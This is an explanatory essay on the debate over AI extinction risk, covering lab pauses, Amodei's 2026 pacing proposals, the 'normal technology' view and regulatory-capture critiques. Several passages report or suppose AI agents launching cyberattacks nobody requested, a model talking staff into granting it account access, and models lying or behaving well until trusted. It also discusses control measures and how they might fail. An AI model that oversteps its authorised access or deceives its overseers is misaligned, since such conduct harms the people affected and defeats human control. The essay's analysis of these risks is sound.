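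OpenAI's second reason was that a halt would not work. In its May 2023 proposal, it wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Yet in the same proposal it suggested that inspectors could enforce safety rules by tracking computing power and energy use. Inspectors who can find a large data centre to audit it can also check that it is idle. Training the biggest models takes buildings full of specialised chips, so a pause of a few years would require monitoring chip factories and data centres, but not ordinary people's laptops.

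A permanent ban would be harder to maintain than a temporary pause. As methods improve, the legal limit on computing power would have to keep falling until it covered quite ordinary machines, and every major country would have to keep enforcing it through changes of government. OpenAI's objection is strong against a ban lasting generations, but it doesn't show that a temporary pause is impossible.

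The third reason was that gradual release lets society adapt. Alexander argued that a company that believed this would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 all came out within four months, before society had adapted to any of them. OpenAI's argument shows that regular releases are better than years of secret work followed by one enormous surprise, but it doesn't establish how fast they should come.

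He also reconstructed some better arguments that OpenAI might have had in mind. One was that researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so a careful developer should build up a lead now and spend it on safety just before the dangerous systems arrive. Another was that using up the easy improvements early would leave progress dependent on huge computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. A third was that an early, frightening accident might bring governments together while there was still time. In all three, labs give up time now to gain time later, and Alexander doubted that they would gain it. DeepMind's lead had not lasted, and rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race.

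### Careful people in a race

The labs' remaining reason to keep building is that if somebody is going to build dangerous AI, it had better be somebody careful. A small example shows how much this argument depends on the race and on the word "careful".

Suppose that two labs can each pause or build. A lab that builds alone wins a prize worth 100. If both build, or both pause and build later, they get 50 each. The chance of disaster is 2% if both pause, 15% if one builds and 20% if both do, and a disaster costs each lab 100. A lab that builds alone can therefore expect 85% of 100 minus 15% of 100, which is 70. The other results follow in the same way:

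| | Lab B pauses | Lab B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 47, B gets 47 | A gets −15, B gets 70 |
| **Lab A builds** | A gets 70, B gets −15 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A does better by building whether B pauses (70 against 47) or builds (20 against −15). B faces the same choice, so they end up in the trap Tegmark described, where both build and get 20 each even though both would have preferred the 47 from a joint pause.

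However, the example treats a disaster as no worse than losing the prize, which makes little sense if the disaster is human extinction. If a disaster counts as −500 instead, a lab does better to pause when the other pauses (39 for pausing, 10 for building) and to build when the other builds (−60 for building, −75 for pausing). The labs then need a way to check on each other more than they need anyone to force them to pause. If a disaster counts as −1,000, a lab should pause even when its rival builds, because joining in only adds to the risk (−150 for pausing, −160 for building).

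So competition alone does not excuse a lab that takes extinction seriously enough. The lab must also believe that its presence makes the race safer. If A thinks that B alone would run a 25% risk of disaster, and that A's influence would lower the risk to 20%, then A should build even when a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000. Unfortunately, B can make the same calculation about A.

In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, Yudkowsky and Soares reported hearing of people so afraid of Demis Hassabis that they felt they had to start their own AI companies to beat him. Alexander recalled that safety researchers in the early 2010s had hoped to avoid a race by letting DeepMind work slowly, until OpenAI's founding in 2015 ended that plan. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic.

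Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave a more specific account of how a careful lab helps. He described a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and rivals copy them. He said that when people join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become much more interested in it. He denied that the idea means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he acknowledged "a real tension", because the approach works better for the leading company, and being ahead also accelerates the field.

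Safety critics disagree about whether a company that believes the warnings must stop building. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argued against the view that a worried company must stop and raise awareness, whatever its rivals do. He still preferred a global pause. If that failed, he wanted the safety-minded companies to be in front, so that they could stop together for as long as their lead allowed and study very advanced models before anyone else caught up. He called this plan dangerous but found it hard to think of a better one if the world could not agree to stop.

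Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that it amounted to the same thing as the openly nationalistic plans he disliked. He summed up both as the belief that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should accelerate. Every competitor can make this argument, and it could be true of one that really is more careful than the rest. But outsiders and rival labs can't tell which one from the argument alone. They would need something they can check, such as inspectors inside the company or a record of giving up profitable releases.

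It is also uncertain whether competitors would simply take the place of a leading lab that closed. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay urging any one of the labs to close, questions whether the others would continue as before if a company worth hundreds of billions announced that it feared killing everyone. No lab has tried this, and a closure might shock governments into acting or hand the company's staff and customers to less worried competitors.

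### Amodei's call to slow down

The argument became much less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

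Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could verify its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made co-operation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In the two-lab example, the evaluators matter most because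 they let each lab see whether the other has slowed down.

Amodei, the head of a leading lab, conceded that capabilities were outrunning the work of making them safe, and that his own company's care was not enough. But he did not accept that the critics had been right in 2023. He wrote that a pause then "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the old argument for saving the lead until later. In 2023, though, researchers had told Alexander that existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle. Amodei also wanted time for public deliberation, which legislators could have begun without a more capable chatbot.

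He did not agree to stop either, explaining that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called in July for a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would spread development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

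Nate Soares (2026), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thought even that would be irrelevant unless the methods changed. His essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published days after Amodei's, held that superhuman AI built with anything like current techniques would most likely kill everyone. He added that a weaker view, that rushing to build it carried at least a 10% chance of extinction, had become mainstream among AI researchers. He asked why the leading companies did not just stop if they were so worried.

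Amodei answered that question in his second essay, in November. He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits were great, and he believed developers could build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop".

That is a clearer trigger than OpenAI's charter offered, but it depends on a belief inside the company. In September, Axios quoted a lab insider who thought Anthropic was doing its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rahulxyz (2026) complained that the labs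 had released several stronger models within weeks of agreeing that they should slow down. A few weeks is too short to judge a change of policy, but the releases do show that agreeing to the principle had not yet delayed a product.

In the November essay, Amodei moved some way towards taking the decision away from the companies. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In an earlier essay, he had wanted transparency rules first and binding ones later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* responded to that essay by calling this order "a negligently risky bet", given how little time Amodei thought was left.

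## The case that AI is a tool and will stay one

The labs and their safety critics disagreed about when to stop, but both thought people might lose control of AI. Others expect people to stay in control no matter how capable the systems become. If they are right, Altman's reassurance will remain true for longer than he claimed, and the extinction warning was wrong.

### IBM's rules for uses

IBM's Christina Montgomery told the Senate that AI was "just a tool" and proposed regulating its uses, an approach she called "precision regulation", according to Hendrix's transcript. Congress would define high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and, for riskier uses, test their systems for bias and other harms.

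If a single model wrote birthday poems and ranked job applicants, IBM's plan might require an assessment for the ranking but not for the poems, however powerful the model was. Altman proposed licensing models based on their abilities, so a weak model that ranked applicants unfairly would need no licence. IBM's plan is therefore suited to many of the harms AI was already causing. It does less to stop someone from using a chatbot to design a pathogen, because a terrorist would ignore the requirement to file an assessment.

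Montgomery said AI systems were "within our control today", which, like Altman's remark about GPT-4, did not cover future systems. IBM sells AI to businesses, so it had a commercial interest in rules that did not restrict the technology itself, although strict rules on high-risk uses would have burdened some of its customers.

### Executives who were not worried

When the extinction statement came out, Yann LeCun of Meta replied on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He thought it was too early to discuss making such AI safe before researchers had a basic design for a machine as clever as a dog. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the supposed threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", and that people who expected machines to take over were projecting human nature onto them. He compared asking how to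 make AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe.

LeCun was right that intelligence need not bring a desire to rule. Evolution gave humans their ambitions, and machines did not evolve. But killing does not require a desire to dominate. Altman's 2015 example was people killing bacteria when they wash their hands. The turbojet comparison is weaker, because engineers could learn from failed engines but could not learn from an AI failure that killed everyone.

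Other executives gave less of an argument. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He expected it to bring abundance to everyone on Earth, but that hope is little evidence that people could control it. His chief technology officer had signed the extinction statement. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". In a later interview he said only that nothing the field was working on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk, a claim Altman could have accepted.

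Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models. A *New Yorker* profile in November 2023 quotes him comparing AI to a microwave oven: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." But someone can understand how a chip multiplies numbers without knowing what a model trained on it will do. Huang also told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, but companies could break that rule.

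These men had an obvious interest in keeping people calm. Nvidia's market value rose from about $420 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and frightened governments might have slowed its sales. Their reassurances count against the view that the whole industry profited from talk of extinction, but they are poor evidence that AI is safe.

Some academics who reject the superintelligence picture have no AI products to sell. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), traced it to the science fiction of the 1990s and called its continued influence on debate "a scandal". The linguist Emily Bender doubts that AI is a single technology. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she described the term as a marketing label from the start, which now covers programs as different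 as chess engines, translation software and protein-shape predictors. If she is right, the claim that AI is just a tool is almost as vague as the claim that it could kill us all.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for AI as a tool in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant that AI, like electricity and the internet, would change society over decades and through people's decisions.

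They meant the phrase to describe today's AI as something people control, and to predict that people will keep that control for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan. They also meant it as a recommendation to treat AI as a tool, because how people treat AI affects what they build. For example, a company that thinks of its AI system as a wise colleague may let the system read everyone's files and make its own decisions about safety, which would make it harder to control.

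This mixture makes the prediction hard to test. If a company gave an AI system too much freedom and lost control of it, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company had ignored their advice. But they also made two narrower predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

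Much of their case is that new technology spreads slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

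Progress is even slower when the work is dangerous. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars also improved them through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because they had to make each version safe enough to collect experience on the road. Hospitals also have good reason to be cautious. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

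An agent may also perform well on average and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor later co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has improved more slowly.

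Slow adoption matters to the extinction debate because it gives people time to find faults before they trust AI with more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the resources humanity needs to survive. They reply that a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and that its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

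### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that this must give AI power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Suppose a bank has an advanced model that can only write reports and a simple program that can move customers' money. The program is less capable but has more power because of what the bank allows each to do.

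People who fear superintelligence expect AI systems to gain power as they become more capable, and humans to lose control of them as a result. They doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting the power that people give AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with an unaided human. Our biology has changed little since our distant ancestors, but we can alter the planet's climate because we have better tools and knowledge. People will have AI's help too, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks in which AI alone would far outperform people using it. Chess is one exception, because speed matters so much. When real work needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people keep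 control of the whole.

The prediction about persuasion matters because the model in the bank could talk an employee into connecting it to the accounts, which would give it power nobody had meant it to have. It could also break in. In 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Capability and power are different, but a capable enough system may be able to use its capability to gain power.

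### Control without a breakthrough

A company that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers could have a clerk approve every payment. But the clerk might soon start clicking "approve" without looking, or a competitor might save money by not using a clerk. Narayanan and Kapoor concede both problems, and regard approval of every action as only one extreme form of oversight.

The company has other options that don't require the agent to have good intentions. It can give the agent access only to invoices and to an account that pays known suppliers, a practice security engineers call least privilege. An automatic circuit breaker can stop all payments when the daily total passes a limit. Holding payments for a day would let staff reverse mistakes, and a simpler, more reliable program could flag unusual payments for a person to check.

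Engineers already use such methods in other fields, so the two authors think keeping control needs no scientific breakthrough. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that achieving control without alignment, meaning without giving a system the right goals, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

They take a similar approach to misuse. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and secure browsers offer better protection than training a model to refuse. For biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment.

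"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, the paper argues, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

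An AI system might behave well in tests and cause harm only after people trust it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told *The New York Times* in an interview quoted by Prospect that "we're catching our AIs lying". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that deception occurs, but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception.

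They therefore oppose licences for powerful models, which Altman wanted, and other attempts to restrict AI to a few developers. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model could affect them all. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, with measures such as early warning systems and stronger defences for computer networks. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, noted that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

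### Taking the human out

One objection is that a customer can turn a developer's tool into something else. For example, a company can run a chatbot's model all day as an agent, with nobody checking its work. Supervision takes time and companies have to pay people to do it, so developers can make their products more attractive by removing the need for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call removing human control an "ever-present temptation", but argue that it makes a system harder to understand and more likely to fail, so poorly controlled AI will not make business sense. Among self-driving car companies, cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence to operate and Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. Where market pressure is too weak, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to keep people in control.

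This is a good answer when accidents are visible and people can trace them to the company responsible, as with a car crash. The paper acknowledges that social media turned out differently. Its harms are hard to trace to particular products, and neither competition nor regulators did enough to prevent them. An AI agent that quietly gives bad advice to millions might be more like social media than a car. The paper also excludes military AI, although an army facing a faster enemy has an especially strong reason to take people out of its decisions.

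The AI Futures Project, whose members include Scott Alexander, disputed the argument about slow adoption in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but the group cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that generative AI took up at most 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024. The group replied that hours are a poor measure, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

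It also argued that the labs themselves would be among the most important early users. A lab can give a new model to its own researchers immediately, and if the model speeds up the design of its successor, slow adoption in hospitals will not delay that work. The AI Futures Project accepted that ordinary controls could work while AI remained near human level. It thought they would work against a superintelligence about as well as a good password works against a determined foreign intelligence service. Such services also have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which is a problem closer to alignment.

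In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that even self-improving AI would still need permission, money, equipment and real-world experiments, which a better technical design would not supply. That is persuasive about curing diseases or rebuilding factories, but less so about cyberattacks, which need only computers. They also wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it, but a lab that uses an agent to work on its own systems is developing and deploying AI at the same time.

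*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, makes the simpler objection that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The history of electricity is good evidence that organisations change slowly, but it can't show that people would keep control of machines that can plan, because electric motors can't.

### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also said they took recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, seriously enough to look for early warnings of it. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

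They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found better ways to run them. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics are wrong to believe that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. They are equally critical of people who defend existing institutions from any disruption, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

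Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but judging whether a research question was worth asking is much harder. When the team had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, so this part of its case could change quickly.

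They now describe alignment as one defence among many and want resilience to become central. None of the four theses that define their new position repeats their 2025 claim that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. They have not withdrawn that claim, but it matters much more to the extinction debate than how long hospitals take to adopt new software.

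## The case that the warnings served the companies

A warning can benefit the person who gives it, whether or not it is true. Critics of the three labs have suggested that talk of extinction might persuade governments to pass laws that only rich companies can afford to obey. It could also keep legislators busy with future machines while today's products escaped regulation, or convince customers and investors that those products were extremely powerful.

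People often make all these charges at once. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, had written that big technology companies were using a "quasi-religious ideology" of existential risk to "promote their products/shore up their position". But a company can promote a product without a new law, and one that hopes to avoid regulation takes a risk by asking for some.

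### Shutting out rivals

The charge of regulatory capture, here meaning the use of rules to shut out rivals, centres on Altman's licensing proposal. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Hendrix. The agency would enforce safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring quotes Altman as wanting the rules to cover both "development and release", so a company might need permission to train a powerful model as well as to sell it.

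Much of the cost of a licence would be the same for a small applicant as for a large one. Suppose the tests, lawyers and paperwork cost $10 million. That is 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion a year, but 50% for one that takes in $20 million. Waiting for approval would also hurt the small company more. A start-up with enough cash for one year may not survive a six-month wait, whereas a large company could keep operating on income from the products it already sells.

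Licensing would pose a further difficulty for open-source developers, who publish a model's weights (the internal numbers that determine what it does) so that anyone can download and adapt it. Many earn nothing from this and could not pay for a licence. If an agency later withdrew the licence, they could not recall the copies already downloaded.

In 2023 the leading companies had some reason to want protection from competition. Researchers had published most of the methods behind ChatGPT, and competitors were already reproducing it. A memo apparently leaked from Google was titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". A moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a business. An article in The Conversation that year quoted Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, as saying that licences "are a kinda moat".

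Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as calling licences for AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea". He said he supported thoughtful regulation, but he told a World Economic Forum audience that he had not expected to spend so much of 2023 trying to convince governments not to outlaw open-source software.

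In a post quoted by Futurism, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Hinton objected to Ng's version of the charge, pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models.

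The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already developed the idea of the inadvertent helper in June, in an essay for his firm, a16z. He used an old comparison from economics, "Baptists and Bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink ruined lives. Bootleggers, who sold drink illegally, profited because the ban closed the bars that would have competed with them. In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and his bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation created what he called a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

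He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave banking as an example. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after promises to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger. Some of that growth came before the Act, which weakens the example. JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and the banking business of Washington Mutual in 2008.

Still, Andreessen's argument works even if the Baptists are sincere and right, as he said himself. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the same allowance in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, where he said that people warning of doom might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Hinton's departure from Google is good evidence that he means what he says, but little evidence of who would gain from a licensing law. To judge that, we have to look at the rules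 the labs proposed.

OpenAI's proposal exempted companies and open-source projects below its threshold, which is a good reply to the charge. Altman also told the senators that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he too opposed regulatory capture. A company that can spend $200 million training a model can probably afford another $10 million for a licence, so a high threshold would spare most of the companies that the fixed cost might ruin.

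Critics answer that thresholds move. OpenAI wrote only of a "significant capability threshold" and did not say where it should be. Even a fixed threshold would cover more companies over time. If training a model at the threshold costs $200 million today, and better chips and methods halve that cost every year, the same model will cost $12.5 million in four years, and a $10 million licence would nearly double the cost.

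Regulators could also lower the threshold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California AI safety bill, in 2025, it asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology advanced. That is sensible, but a small company then can't rely on today's exemption. In written answers to the Senate, Altman described a threshold that would rise as developers showed stronger models to be safe. Small companies could then build models as strong as those the leaders had already shown to be safe without needing a licence, but they would need one to build anything stronger. The leaders would also need licences for their new models, though they could afford them more easily.

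The accusers also had money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer, Meta, released its models for others to build on. Financial interests disprove neither their accusations nor OpenAI's warnings.

### Putting off rules

A company can also ask for regulation in order to delay it. Its chief executive calls for strict rules on machines that nobody has built, while the products it sells face few rules. OpenAI's May 2023 proposal fits this description fairly well. OpenAI called for inspections for superintelligence and suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI's capabilities, but favored light treatment of existing systems.

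Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that focusing on extinction appealed to companies because it would cost them less than reducing bias, false information and surveillance. Companies have to pay staff to work on those problems, and Calo noted that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics teams. He expected action against extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

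Warning about extinction costs the companies little money, but the inspections and limits that OpenAI described would be expensive if governments imposed them. Calo's argument therefore works only if the companies expected governments to take many years or to do nothing.

On the day the extinction statement came out, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They objected to the phrase "global priority" because they thought a priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought such a system was still a way off and needed a major scientific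 advance, as the three suspected, then more urgent harms should come first.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the danger is perhaps ten years away but preparing for it will take ten years. Amodei made a similar argument to the senators about biological weapons, with a much shorter interval. Lazar and colleagues made a stronger point when they asked why anyone should trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it would not do the hard work on those it already faced. They also thought a "rogue human" with AI's help would be able to do any given harm long before a rogue machine could.

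Researchers who had spent years studying the harms of existing AI often reacted with more anger. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. One of its engineers, Dylan Baker, told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and that it distracted regulators from exploited labour and stolen data. In its own statement, the institute attributed AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The objection is partly about blame. If a health insurer's software wrongly refuses someone treatment, the patient can sue the company, but it is not obvious whom to sue over a hypothetical machine that turns on humanity.

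Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argued in a 2023 TED talk that worrying about existential risk distracts from AI's carbon emissions, its bias and its use of artists' work without consent. Days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the EU's new AI rules were too strict, though he soon said the company had no plans to leave. Emily Bender told The Atlantic (*AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, 2023) that it sounded as though "actual, sensible regulation is threatening the business model". Several other researchers and critics told the magazine they were sceptical of the rhetoric, and the magazine reported that the rules the companies proposed seemed "defanged and self-serving".

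In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that AI companies had found a new method, which was to draw attention to possible future harm instead of disputing the evidence of current harm.

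He pointed out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules AI companies had accepted in the United States. Kayser-Bril wrote that a few months afterwards she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

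This sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warning caused the weakening, and the EU did pass the Act in 2024. Kayser-Bril also relied on Elon Musk's support for the March 2023 pause letter, which few people at the leading labs signed. He doubted that executives had planned the strategy at a secret meeting. He thought it more likely that they had noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

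### Different charges, different lobbying

People use "regulatory capture" for both of these charges, which makes them easy to confuse. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a study based on academic literature and media reports, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and counted control of the public narrative as part of the problem. In that broad sense, a company that distracts legislators has captured them just as much as one that gets them to ban its competitors, though the two companies would want different laws.

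If a bill required every company selling a chatbot to pay $10 million for an independent audit, starting next January, a company that wanted to shut out rivals should support it, because it could pay and most of its small competitors couldn't. It should also oppose any exemption for small firms. A company that wanted to put off rules should oppose the bill or, failing that, try to make the audit voluntary, postpone the starting date or restrict the requirement to models more powerful than any on sale. It would have no particular reason to object to an exemption for small firms.

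Altman's remark about leaving Europe therefore supports the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to delay rules. It fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI wanted heavy regulation to crush its rivals, because the European rules would have burdened many of those rivals too. A company could pursue both aims by backing a licence for its most dangerous challengers while resisting rules on its own current products. But it can't both support and oppose the same audit, so its private lobbying is better evidence than its public speeches.

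### A product powerful enough to end the world

Critics who called the warnings hype argued that they served as advertising, whether or not they led to any law. On this view, people who believed that AI could end the world would also believe that it could do office work such as writing a sales report.

The technology columnist Brian Merchant made this case in *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), two months before the extinction statement. He asked why an executive like Altman, who had called himself "a little bit scared", would keep telling the public how worried he was about his own product. Merchant thought these warnings attracted two groups of customers. Ordinary people would try ChatGPT out of curiosity about something so frightening. Large companies, which he expected to provide most of OpenAI's income, would buy its products for fear of being left behind.

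For the second part he drew on the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they feared competitors would do it first. OpenAI had just published a paper with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimating that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19% of jobs. A manager who read about that estimate might buy the technology before finding out whether it worked.

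That plausibly explains why OpenAI might exaggerate AI's effect on jobs, but it explains warnings of extinction less well. Noble's managers wanted machines that would save them money, and the risk of extinction gives a manager no similar reason to buy AI quickly. Such warnings could help sales only indirectly, by making AI seem very powerful.

Other dangerous industries don't advertise this way. Airlines rarely mention crashes, and Kayser-Bril noted that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of an accident. But passengers get nothing from an aeroplane's ability to crash, whereas an AI model's most dangerous abilities may be the ones customers want, so a warning that would ruin an airline might work as advertising for AI. For example, a model that has enough biological knowledge to help design a pathogen may also be able to help design a drug.

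Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that helps to sell its target. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a company might announce that its software will soon do the work of lawyers. A critic accepts the claim and warns that lawyers will lose their jobs. Newspapers report the warning, and readers believe that the software can do legal work, although neither the company nor the critic has shown that it can.

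One example in Merchant's column is a March 2023 tweet by Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut. Murphy wrote that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry and had then shared what it learned with anyone who asked. He added, "We aren't ready." None of this had happened. Murphy was trying to warn people about the technology, but he credited it with abilities and intentions that even its makers did not claim.

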